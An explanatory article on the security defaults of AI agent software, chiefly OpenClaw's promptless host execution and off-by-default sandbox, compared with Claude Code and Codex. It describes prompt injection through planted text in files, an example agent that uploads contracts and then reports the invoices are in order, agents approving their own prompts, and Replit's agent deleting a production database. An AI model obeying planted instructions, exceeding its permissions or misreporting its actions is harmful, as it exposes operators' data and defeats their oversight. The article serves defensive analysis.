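# Insecure default settings in AI agent software: full system access, sandboxing off and inherited credentials

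## What agent software can do on a computer, and why its default settings matter

Agent software lets a language model act through tools, whereas a chatbot only returns text. The software checks the model's text for requests in a set format and carries them out, such as running a command in a shell (the text interface to an operating system), opening a file, filling in a form in a browser or sending an email. Products range from coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to personal assistants that people reach by chat message. The operator is the person or organisation that installs and runs the agent, and the agent uses the operator's access rights. The host is the computer the agent runs on.

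All agent software has settings that control, for instance, whether a command needs a person's approval or which folders the agent can open. A default is the setting that applies when the operator hasn't chosen one. Agent security depends heavily on defaults because most people leave them unchanged, as they did with software before language models.

The best documented case is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that operators host themselves and talk to through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. It can run shell commands, read and write files, and manage mail and calendars (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*). The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, then Moltbot for three days, then OpenClaw, and it spread very quickly in the last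 week of that month.

### One request, from message to operating system

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how agents like OpenClaw handle a request. An operator's message to such an assistant, such as "tidy my invoices", would take the same route.

The message first reaches the gateway, the long-running process that receives messages, holds credentials and dispatches tools. The gateway checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The software then assembles a long text for the model from standing instructions, recent conversation, stored notes about the operator, descriptions of the available tools and the message. Some tools ship with the product, and others come from MCP servers, which are programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, to offer tools or data to agents.

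The model responds with a tool request, such as a command to list the downloads folder. The software runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. The next request may open a PDF, and the one after that may search the mailbox for attachments. After a few rounds, the agent has created a folder and moved forty files into it. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is done or the software reaches its step limit. The gateway then delivers a short reply.

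The model only produces text. The agent software starts a command in response, and the operating system decides whether to allow it based on the account the command runs under. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, uses the word "principal" for the entity that holds authorisations and is accountable for their use. Here the principal is the operator's account. The model has no account of its own, so ordinary file permissions do not distinguish its requests from the operator's. If the operator may delete the 2019 tax records, so may any command the agent starts, whether the operator wanted the deletion, the model misjudged the job, or a stranger's text led the model to request it.

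Host execution means running the agent's commands directly on the host, with the rights of the account that started the agent. Security engineers call such rights ambient authority, because the program holds them automatically from where it runs and does not have to name them in each request. The agent can also act on other systems with its operator's access. It searches the mailbox by presenting a token that the operator once stored, and the mail provider's server accepts the token because it is valid, even though nobody granted it for sorting invoices. Inherited credentials are the passwords, keys, tokens and logged-in sessions that an agent can use because its operator can.

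Makers can put controls between the model's request and its execution. An approval prompt asks the operator to allow or refuse an action. A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. With a suitable sandbox, the invoice agent could open only the downloads folder, whatever the model requested. Software can also fail closed, meaning that it refuses an action when a required protection is missing, such as when the sandbox does not start. Written rules for the model are much weaker. Pirch and colleagues note that the security guidance in an agent's instruction files takes effect only through the model, so text that arrives later can override it.

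### Why an agent is not like other programs the same user starts

A word processor also runs with its user's full rights, but this is usually tolerable because, macros aside, the text of a letter opened in it can't control what it does. Text can control an agent through prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats part of a web page, message or file as instructions. For example, one of the forty invoices might contain a line meant for the agent rather than the accounts department. The model receives the operator's request and the invoice as one run of text, with no built-in way to mark one part as instructions and the other as material to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges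 can induce to act for them. NCSC researchers also warned, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, that engineers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, although they can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

How often the trick works varies widely. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks on agents, reports that agents were compromised in 19.6% of attack runs on average when a language model judged the outcome, and in 15.4% when a fixed check was used. By the language model's judgment, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

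In other tests, attacks succeeded far less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models working behind Anthropic's automatic command checker. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Codex's own automatic reviewer and 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode. Anthropic commissioned the test in which its own product did best, but the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which hardly favoured Anthropic. Even a low success rate matters when anyone who knows the operator's email address can try as often as they like. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary, whether an outsider's text or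 the model's own error caused the harmful action.

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can try to influence or enter it. For the invoice agent, that means every incoming mail, every PDF in the folder and possibly the gateway's network port. A gateway that listens only on loopback (the address 127.0.0.1) accepts connections only from the same machine, while one that listens on all interfaces (0.0.0.0) may be open to the whole internet. The blast radius is everything an attacker can read or damage once one component is compromised. With host execution and inherited credentials, the blast radius of a single misread invoice is roughly whatever the operator could do at that computer.

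### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection mechanisms because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. One, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a program starts with no access, and the designer lists the conditions for granting it.

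Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default rests on how mistakes are discovered. If a designer forgets to permit something, the program fails at once and someone complains, but if the designer forgets to forbid something, the program still works and the gap can stay open for years. For example, if an agent has too little access to sort invoices, the operator notices that afternoon. If it has far too much, it still sorts them correctly, so the operator sees no sign of a problem. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about single access decisions inside a system, not the settings a product ships with, but the same reasoning applies.

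"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines least privilege as the principle that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. An agent that sorts invoices needs only to read one folder and some mail attachments and to write to one other folder, but under host execution it has all the access of the user's account.

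Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their eight principles, including these two, "serve best as warnings" that a design needs a second look, so neither is an absolute rule. Makers of convenient software can fairly cite another of the eight, psychological acceptability, which requires a protection to be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly. Few operators will keep using an agent that can do nothing until they have written a page of permissions.

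### How many people keep a default

*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an informal experiment from the early days of personal computers, in which several hundred people mailed in the settings file from their copy of Microsoft Word. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, so about 95% were working without it. It was off only because a programmer had temporarily filled the file with zeroes, which meant "off", and nobody ever supplied the intended values. The users whom Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason for the setting.

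More recent work supports this, though its numbers are less certain. Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 392 people for *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, and 60.6% said they mostly accept the default settings. The researchers estimate that 91% of the routers ran on defaults, but that figure relies on people's own accounts and assumes that visiting technicians change nothing. Even among respondents with a background in information technology, about a third said they accept the defaults to get the equipment working and will change things later if necessary.

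In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agent installations, one setting can be open or closed, and 5% of operators change it whatever the default. If the maker ships it open, 50 operators close it and 950 installations stay exposed, whereas if the maker ships it closed, only the 50 installations whose operators open it are exposed. The operators are equally careful in both cases, so the nineteenfold difference comes from the maker's choice of default, which may have been made casually.

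Agent users change their settings more than most software users do. Spool found that programmers and designers, unlike other users, had often changed more than 40% of their settings, and coding agents sell mainly to programmers. Of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey, 38.2% currently ran their agent in a sandbox, 10.3% had stopped using one and 51.5% had never tried one. Most of those without a sandbox said they had never considered it. The sample was small, technical and drawn partly from the author's own contacts, and Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal.

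The movement toward looser settings is at least as strong as the movement toward stricter ones. Claude Code used to ask before running most commands by default. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Rules covering any command accounted for 5%, and another 43% were broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts, but they come from actual use rather than a questionnaire.

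The contrast in the example shrinks when those rates are applied. With protection off by default, about 618 of the 1,000 installations go without it. With protection on by default, between 250 and 480 still end up open, depending on whether the count uses bypassed sessions or users with very broad rules. These figures are rough because a sandbox and an approval prompt are different protections, and the two groups of users are not the same. The default still decides the outcome for well over 100 of the 1,000 installations, and probably for many more among people who are not programmers, but protection that is on by default lasts only as long as operators are willing to tolerate it.

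### Bugs, misconfigurations and insecure defaults

News reports on agent security tend to run together three problems that have different remedies.

A software bug makes code do something its makers did not intend. Pirch and colleagues counted over 100 OpenClaw entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, between the project's release in November 2025 and their May 2026 paper. Five were critical and 41 were high severity. The makers fix a bug by releasing a patch, which operators then install.

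A misconfiguration is caused by the operator. OpenClaw's gateway listens on loopback by design, and its documentation recommends a protected tunnel for remote access, but many operators expose it directly to the public internet. Underhill reports that the scanning company Censys found 21,639 reachable instances on 31 January 2026, most of which still required an access token. Fixing the problem requires correcting the setting on each of those machines.

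An insecure default leaves an installation exposed even though the code works as intended and the operator has changed nothing. According to OpenClaw's security documentation in May 2026, for example, commands ran on the host without approval prompts unless the operator tightened the setting. The maintainers called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). They also usually closed reports of prompt injection without action if the injection did not get past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This position is consistent, but it means that a count of CVE entries will largely miss this kind of exposure, and that installing every patch on the day it is released will not remove it.

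The line between the last two problems is disputable. The same documentation offers stricter settings that an operator can copy in about a minute, and a maker that publishes such settings can say that anyone who never found them misconfigured the product.

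## Commands that run with the user's full rights and without asking

As of November 2026, an OpenClaw installation with default settings immediately runs any shell command the model requests, with the full rights of the operator's account. The sandbox is off, so commands run directly on the host, and the policy that could block commands or hold them for approval allows all of them. That policy had a stricter default until April 2026, and most other makers of agent software have chosen different defaults.

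### From a proposed command to a running one

To run a command, the model writes a request for the command tool, which OpenClaw calls "exec". The request contains the command and sometimes a folder to run it in or a time limit. Unless the operator has chosen a machine, the agent software sends the command to a sandbox if one is running and otherwise to the gateway host, the computer where the gateway process runs. Operators can also pair other machines, called nodes, such as a Mac with the companion app installed.

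A policy layer of ordinary program code then decides what happens to the request. OpenClaw holds one set of rules in its main configuration and another on the machine that will run the command. The stricter of the two applies, with a few exceptions for full-permission sessions, according to OpenClaw's reference page *Exec approvals*. Anthropic describes a similar division in Claude Code, where the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or a project file affect only what the model tries to do. An attacker who fools the model therefore still has to get past any rules that are set.

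If the policy allows the command, the agent software has the operating system run it under the operator's account. After that, the policy layer no longer controls the command, which can change or delete any file the account can.

One setting with five values controls the policy layer.

| Value | A command on the operator's list | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| deny | Does not run | Does not run |
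| allowlist | Runs | Does not run, and nobody gets a question |
| ask | Runs | Waits for a person to allow or refuse it |
| auto | Runs | Goes to a second model, which allows it once, refuses it or passes it to a person |
| full | Runs | Runs |

The list names programs that may run without the user's approval, and every part of a chained command must match it. An entry can allow a program with any arguments or only with particular ones. Allowing a text-search tool adds little risk, but allowing an interpreter with any arguments lets the agent do nearly anything the user can, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. OpenClaw has an extra check for code passed directly to an interpreter in a command, but it is off by default.

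Suppose the operator of the invoice agent has put the programs that show and move files on the allowlist. The agent looks through the downloads folder and moves forty files. One invoice contains a planted instruction, which leads the agent to request a command that would upload a folder of contracts. Under "allowlist", the upload fails. Under "ask", the operator is asked to approve the command and may well notice that it has nothing to do with invoices. Under "auto", the request goes to a second model first. Under "full", the command uploads the contracts, and the agent then reports that the invoices are in order.

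### How "full" became the default

OpenClaw's November 2026 page lists the defaults on two separate lines. Commands on gateway and node hosts default to "full", and asking defaults to "off". The page advises operators to prefer allowlists when possible. Its sample policy file has "deny" as the general setting and is set to ask about anything not on the list. A reader who skims the page could easily mistake the sample for the default.

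The default was stricter until the spring. OpenClaw's *Exec Tool*, in an undated copy from before the change, gives the default as "allowlist" for gateway and node hosts, with a prompt for any command not on the list. OSV's *macOS optional allowlist basename matching could bypass path-based policy*, a vulnerability record for a version from February 2026, describes the default installation as "deny". The two do not quite match, perhaps because the OSV record concerns only Mac nodes, but under either setting an unfamiliar command did not run automatically.

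Version 2026.4.2 reversed this in early April. In the release notes, OpenClaw (2026) described the change as making host commands "default to YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"). The maintainers listed two relocated plugin settings under breaking changes, but put the new command default further down in an ordinary list and gave no reason for it. Operators who had never touched the setting presumably stopped getting prompts once they installed the update.

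By 17 April, OpenClaw's reference page *Exec approvals* included the sentence "This is now the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". The maintainers also removed what remained of the older checks. OpenClaw's list of fixes for version 2026.4.20 includes a change that stopped a script check from rejecting some commands when approval prompts were off. According to the documentation packaged with a May release, also titled *Exec approvals*, the software adds no separate test for disguised commands in this mode. OpenClaw's page of 7 May no longer included the word "now" and presented running commands without prompts simply as the default. In September, the session setting was labelled "Default (Full Access)" and also let an agent make permitted changes to OpenClaw's own configuration without a prompt, according to OpenClaw.

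A second default, the fallback for when the policy requires a prompt but nobody can answer it, changed twice in the same months. This happens when, for example, the operator is asleep or the app that displays prompts is closed. In mid-March the fallback was to refuse the command, according to a dated copy of OpenClaw's *Exec Approvals*. The April release changed the documented host fallback to "full", which runs the command, to match the new promptless default. The May documentation was inconsistent, giving "deny" near the top of the page and "full" in the table of defaults. In the June edition of *Exec approvals*, the software refuses if the operator leaves the fallback out, and the November page keeps that rule.

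The June correction matters to a fairly small group. With the default settings, the agent never prompts for approval, so the fallback is never used. The correction protects operators who have turned prompts on and then leave the agent working overnight. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, the software now blocks the command, whereas in April and May it could apparently run the command without approval.

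### A second model as the reviewer

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, published in May 2026, conceded that the promptless mode was "too blunt" to be the only good answer for everyday use and introduced the "auto" value as a middle course. Commands on the list run. For any other command, the software sends a reviewing model the command and its arguments, the folder, the names of the environment variables (without their contents), the machine and the results of an automatic analysis of the command's structure. The reviewing model can approve a single execution if the risk is low. A person decides if the case is ambiguous or riskier, or if the reviewer times out. The operator can choose a stronger model for reviewing than for the agent's ordinary work.

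The reviewer is a language model, and an attacker may have influenced the text it reads. OpenClaw instructs it to treat the command, the file names and everything else in the packet as untrusted, and to hand the decision to a person if any of that text contains instructions for the reviewer. This helps, but a model can fail to follow its instructions.

The maintainers wrote, "We are not changing the default today," and added that they would consider it for more users if the mode proved useful. In July the documentation had a section headed "Recommended default", where OpenClaw advised "auto" for coding agents, but the software still shipped with "full". By November the reviewer could now allow medium-risk commands as well as low-risk ones, and it could refuse a command outright and give the agent a reason. Three refusals in a row brought in a person on the gateway host (OpenClaw's *Permission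 modes*). That page no longer had the heading "Recommended default", but it still advised "auto" for coding agents.

OpenAI had released a similar reviewer for Codex on 30 April. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because training has optimised the main agent to finish the user's task, so that agent tends to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A reviewer whose only job is to judge the request has less reason to approve it without scrutiny.

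Anthropic went furthest and made review by a model the default. From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Reading and most edits inside the working folder go ahead without review, and a classifier (a second model that judges proposed actions) checks nearly everything else. When Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier, it removes the contents of files and web pages, so instructions planted in an invoice, for example, cannot reach the classifier directly. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the operator for approval. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

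The Trajectory Labs test comes closest to measuring how much such a reviewer helps. Attacks on Codex succeeded less than a third as often with its reviewer as in Full Access mode. But Full Access, as OpenAI defines it, also turns off Codex's sandbox, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the reviewer.

### How other products compare

The broadest comparison is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a survey of 21 widely used agent products for coding, computer use and business. The three researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked from official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports as of April 2026, and did not test the software. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the material and agreed on a scheme, then one coded the rest while the other spot-checked it.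 The survey therefore shows what makers had written about their products, and individual entries may contain errors.

Fifteen of the 21 products had some form of runtime approval, the survey's term for approval prompts. Wang and colleagues also sorted products by what happens before the operator configures anything:

- Open defaults allow every action. Their examples are Aider, Copilot CLI's YOLO mode and Cursor's Auto-Run.
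- Partial defaults allow common actions and hold back dangerous ones, as in Claude Code's former ask mode and in Cursor, which edited files automatically but asked about shell commands.
- Closed defaults refuse actions until someone permits them. The paper puts Codex, Gemini CLI's restricted mode and Copilot CLI's directory-by-directory trust here.
- Tiered defaults differ between layers of the same product. The examples are OpenClaw and Amazon's Bedrock.

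Cursor and Copilot CLI each appear twice because the open group includes Auto-Run and YOLO mode, which are not defaults and have to be switched on by the user. Without these modes, Aider is the only named product left in the group. The paper puts it there because it has no sandbox, which does not mean that it runs commands without asking.

This loose definition weakens the survey's most striking claim, that default-open stances are "the source of every public incident in our corpus". The passage names only one incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, and Replit Agent does not appear in the paper's table of default stances. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an over-broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. That is a real failure of permissions, and it may well have been a default,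 but it concerns what the agent could reach more than whether anyone approved the command. The survey also mentions incidents involving Aider but describes none of them. The claim is plausible, but showing that open defaults cause more harm would require a list of incidents, the settings in force at the time of each and some idea of how many people used each setting, none of which the paper provides.

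The "tiered" label for OpenClaw also needs correcting. Wang and colleagues wrote that OpenClaw denies by default at the agent layer and allows tools inside the sandbox, citing a security analysis from March 2026, before version 2026.4.2. The label roughly fits the older defaults. Even in November the documentation distinguished between layers, with "deny" for a sandbox host and "full" for gateway and node hosts. But OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the operator turns it on, so on an untouched installation commands run on the gateway host, where the setting is "full". By the survey's definitions, an OpenClaw installed after early April belongs in the open group, and it is a clearer example than any in the paper.

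The table below covers only approval. A product that seldom requires approval may still confine its commands tightly, as Codex does. According to OpenAI, Codex running locally has no network access by default and can typically touch only the current workspace. The table also includes Docker, which documents a default for its agent tool.

| Product | What happens when the operator has chosen nothing | As of | Source |
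|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Commands on gateway and node hosts run without asking | November 2026 | OpenClaw |
| Claude Code (2.1.283 or later, interactive) | A second model reviews most actions other than reads and edits in the working folder | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Docker's agent tool | Read-only tools run, everything else asks | August 2026 | Docker |
| Codex | Commands run inside the sandbox, and the user decides on requests to go beyond it | May 2026 | OpenAI |
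| Cursor | File edits run, shell commands ask | April 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | Restricted mode, which asks before every action | April 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Copilot CLI | Asks command by command, after the user has trusted the directory | April 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Aider | Classed as open for lack of a sandbox, with no approval step listed | April 2026 | Wang and colleagues |

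The last four rows have the weakest support because they rely on the survey, which is seven months old, instead of the makers' current documentation. Defaults can change in that time, and both OpenClaw and Claude Code changed theirs during 2026. Both used to ask a person for approval by default, but OpenClaw removed the check and Claude Code now has a model do it. Claude Code's unattended runs from a script still start in manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for it.

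### Do constant prompts train people to click yes?

The usual defence of running commands without asking is that prompts stop working when there are too many. Nearly every request is harmless, so people learn to approve requests without reading them. In Wang and colleagues' example, asking Claude Code to refactor a login module can set off dozens of prompts.

This is hard to fix by telling people to concentrate. Suppose, as a plausible example, that an operator gets 50 prompts on each of 250 working days, or 12,500 a year. Reading them properly, at ten seconds each, would take about 35 hours. If five are dangerous, the operator reads for seven hours for each one caught, without knowing in advance whether there are any to catch. Skimming is a reasonable response to those odds, but an attack can succeed if the operator skims a single dangerous prompt and approves it.

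There is decent evidence that this happens with agents, though it is mostly indirect and comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Anthropic's usage figures from June 2026 show that many Claude Code users write rules to avoid the prompts or bypass the checks altogether. According to Claw Times, a news site covering agents, OpenAI found its own staff switching to Full Access, writing rules that allowed whole categories of commands, and approving actions without understanding them. Claw Times also reports that interruptions fell roughly 200-fold under OpenAI's automatic reviewer, compared with the default approval mode. OpenClaw's maintainers call their own ask mode "noisy for busy agents".

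Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of browser security warnings without reading them. This kind of figure is widely repeated but deserves less weight, because the study they cite is about professional analysts in security operations centres and the alarms they handle. It may be relevant to fatigue in general, but it did not measure people ignoring browser warnings. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also draw the opposite lesson from browser warnings, writing that people's behaviour improved when researchers simplified the wording, showed warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic.

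The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show that people avoid approval prompts, but not how often people approve a harmful command when they do get a prompt. The case for removing prompts would be much stronger with that number, because removing a check that stops 2% of harmful commands gives up much less protection than removing one that stops 60%.

Prompt fatigue does not justify making "full" the default, even if it is as bad as the makers believe. Three of OpenClaw's five values, "deny", "allowlist" and "full", never produce an ordinary policy prompt, and a fourth, "auto", produces few. Any of these four would relieve an operator worn down by prompts, but only "full" does so by letting everything run. The others make the agent less useful, because an agent restricted to a list will fail at tasks its operator did not foresee. That is a serious drawback for an assistant whose appeal is that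 it can do almost anything, and it is a more honest argument for the default than fatigue. Sandboxing also reduces prompts, by making most commands safe enough to run without asking.

Researchers have tried to ask users for fewer decisions while still keeping them involved. Wang and colleagues report that RTBAS, an experimental system that asks only about risky actions, stopped every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss in usefulness. Another system, AutoPermissions, predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That is accurate enough to draft a policy that a person will check, but without supervision the system would get about one decision in seven wrong. The survey found no product using risk-based screening like that of RTBAS in April, and it interpreted the lack of automatic checks on users' intent as a sign that makers had learned to rely on people. That interpretation has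 since become hard to defend because Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code now have automatic reviewers.

Products most often reduce approval prompts with a button that allows the same action from then on. Approval given for one command can remain in force for months. Wang and colleagues found that permissions mostly widen during a session and rarely shrink, a pattern they call scope creep. They named Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Cognition's coding agent Devin as products where this happens.

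Some makers have since narrowed what the button grants. In OpenClaw, it authorises only the same command with the same arguments, and since version 2026.8.1 only in the folder where the operator approved it. For scheduled jobs, OpenClaw added a page where operators can see each standing permission and how often the agent has used it, and can revoke it. By default, these permissions still last until someone revokes them. Claude Code suspends the broadest rules, including those that allow any shell command, while a session is in auto mode.

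### What a prompt cannot do

An approval prompt controls only whether a command starts. If the operator allows a script that sorts invoices, every line of it runs with all the rights of the account, including a line that deletes a folder. The OpenClaw project says approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution but do not form a boundary between users or make files read-only. It treats anyone who can authenticate to the gateway as a trusted operator.

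The prompt also displays a command, which often describes its effects poorly. Someone who knows shells can judge a short command, but a person who started using a chat assistant to sort invoices probably cannot. Some products give users even less information. Wang and colleagues found that the default prompts in Manus, a general-purpose agent, and in ChatGPT's Actions ask for permission with almost no context.

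A file can also change between approval and execution, so that what runs differs from what the operator read. To prevent this, OpenClaw records the exact command, the folder and, where it can identify one, the script file. It refuses to run the command if the script file has changed. For commands on nodes, it ignores later edits to the command or folder and uses the recorded version. The maintainers call the file check "best-effort" because an interpreter can load more code in ways the check does not track.

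Many actions don't trigger an approval prompt. OpenClaw's approvals apply to commands on a host, and separate rules govern other tools such as the browser. Claude Code's manual mode lets the agent read files in the working folder without asking. A planted instruction reaches the model when the agent reads it, so the model may already be pursuing the attacker's goal when the first approval prompt appears, and it may give a sensible explanation for the command it proposes.

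An agent that can operate the mouse and keyboard might click "allow" on its own request. On Macs, OpenClaw keeps its approval windows out of the screenshots it gives the agent and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. These guards do not cover browser automation or other automation software on the same machine. The maintainers advise operators not to combine ask mode with unrestricted computer control for a model they do not trust, and they call the guards hardening, "not an isolation boundary". Docker also considers the restricted mode in its agent tool to be hardening rather than isolation, and directs anyone who wants real isolation to a sandbox.

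## Sandboxing that must be switched on

If the invoice agent's operator approves a harmful script by mistake, a sandbox can still keep the script out of every folder except downloads. In autumn 2026, OpenClaw and Claude Code both had sandboxes that operators had to turn on. Codex had its sandbox on by default, according to OpenAI's documentation from June.

### What a sandbox restricts

Most sandboxes limit which folders a command can read and, usually more strictly, which it can change. They may also hide the operator's other running programs so that a command cannot inspect or stop them. A sandbox either cuts the network connection or sends traffic through a proxy, a relay program that checks each destination against a list. Some sandboxes also start commands without environment variables, the named values that a program passes to the programs it starts, because these often contain access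 keys.

The lightest sandboxes use rules in the host's operating system. The kernel, the core of that system, handles every request to open a file or a connection, and it can apply extra rules to one program and everything it starts. macOS has Seatbelt built in for this, and many Linux tools use bubblewrap. A container gives programs their own file system, process list and network, but these programs normally share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

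The setup ratings below are for Claude Code and come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, as of November 2026.

| Type of sandbox | What the agent can still reach | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules around shell commands | Files the rules leave open, approved network addresses, and anything the agent's other tools can reach | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux |
| Operating-system rules around the whole agent | Files the rules leave open and approved network addresses | Low |
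| Container | Shared folders, credentials inside the container, approved network addresses and the host's kernel | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Shared folders, credentials inside the machine and approved network addresses | High |
| Virtual machine in the maker's cloud | The copied project and approved network addresses, but not the operator's computer | None |

Even a virtual machine does not protect a folder that the operator has shared with it. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can alter the project's code. A sandboxed agent also still sends the files it reads to the model's provider.

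### OpenClaw's open outer default and strict inner ones

An April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes three sandbox modes. With "off", every tool runs on the host. With "all", every session (a conversation with its own history) runs its tools in a sandbox. With "non-main", tools run on the host for the operator's main conversation and in a sandbox for group chats and channels.

The "non-main" mode helps when the danger comes from who is talking to the agent, since strangers may post in a group. It offers much less protection against harmful content the agent reads. The operator makes the invoice request in the main conversation, so an instruction planted in one of the forty files would reach an agent whose commands run on the host. In February 2026, OpenClaw also routed all direct messages into the main session by default, so under "non-main" anyone the operator had approved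 to message the agent would have shared the unsandboxed session.

The April page describes "non-main" as the "default if you want normal chats on host", which a hurried reader could mistake for the shipped setting. A September copy of OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says more clearly that "Sandboxing is off by default." The maintainers explain that OpenClaw as shipped is "a personal assistant for one trusted operator". But the invoices come from other people, so they may be unsafe even if the operator is trusted.

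Once the sandbox is on, its defaults are strict. In the standard container, commands have no network access, cannot change system files and run without administrator powers. As of April, they also did not inherit the host's environment variables and had access only to a separate workspace, unless the operator shared the agent's usual one. Operators can share other folders, but OpenClaw blocks common credential locations, such as the folders for SSH keys and Amazon cloud logins. It also blocks links to those folders, because it checks each path again after following any links. An override can expand the list of folders that operators may share, but as of September no setting turned off the list of blocked folders.

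The maintainers have therefore applied fail-safe defaults quite rigorously inside the sandbox container, but a default installation never creates that container. Switching the sandbox to "all" tightly confines the agent's tools, which run unconfined by default.

Some parts of OpenClaw run outside the sandbox even when it is switched on. The gateway, which holds the credentials and the configuration, runs on the host, and plugins run inside the gateway process. Any command tool that the operator has explicitly exempted from the sandbox by marking it "elevated" also runs on the host. The browser has its own optional sandbox, and a separate setting lets sandboxed sessions control the browser on the host. OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", though it materially limits access to files and processes.

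### The sandbox setting that ran commands on the host

In early 2026, OpenClaw had separate settings for where commands ran and whether the sandbox was on. The location defaulted to "sandbox", but the sandbox mode defaulted to "off". OpenClaw's *Security* warned that with this combination, commands ran directly on the gateway host. The warning is in a copy from February 2026, packaged with what appears to be a fork of the project. An operator who saw "sandbox" in the location setting could reasonably have concluded that the agent was confined.

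According to the same warning, these commands needed no approval unless the operator had set the location to the gateway and configured approvals there. Someone who chose "sandbox" could therefore have less protection than someone who chose the host and turned on approvals. The warning also weakens the case that OpenClaw's defaults were strict before April. The allowlist policy at that time covered commands sent to the gateway host, but a default installation sent its commands to "sandbox". If the warning was accurate, those commands ran on the host without going through the policy.

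OpenClaw had an audit command that detected the mismatch, but operators had to run it themselves. The command rated the mismatch as a warning, whereas it gave a critical rating to a configuration file that other users of the computer could read.

By September the maintainers had changed this. According to OpenClaw, the command now fails if an operator explicitly chooses the sandbox and no sandbox is configured. While a sandbox is active, the software also rejects individual requests to run on the host. Operators who have chosen nothing still get host execution, so the change helps only those who asked for a sandbox. They are the most likely to rely on one, perhaps by giving the agent riskier work.

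Suppose an operator turns on a sandbox in March and removes the container software in June while clearing disk space. If the agent fails closed, the next invoice job stops with an error, and the operator finds the cause that day. If it falls back to running on the host, the job succeeds, and the operator may not notice the missing sandbox for a year. This example applies Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about how people discover mistakes to a protection that disappears after installation. Failing closed is a nuisance when the agent stops while its operator is travelling, and the maker will probably get a complaint.

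### Claude Code, Codex and agents in the cloud

Claude Code's sandbox was off by default in October 2026, according to Anthropic. The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files or fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. MCP servers on the same machine and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) have the operator's full access. The built-in reading tool can still open a file that the sandbox settings block from shell commands, unless a permission rule also blocks it.

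With the sandbox on, commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, but they can read nearly the whole computer. This includes credential files, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. OpenClaw's inner defaults are stricter on this point. Claude Code's sandbox starts with no approved network addresses, and the operator or, in auto mode, the classifier must decide on each new one. Claude Code also stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, since a command that could edit them could give itself more access.

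If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. In May, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said Claude Code showed a warning when this happened. The October documentation describes the fallback without mentioning a warning, although the software may still show one. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead of running commands without the sandbox, and Anthropic recommends it to organisations that require sandboxing.

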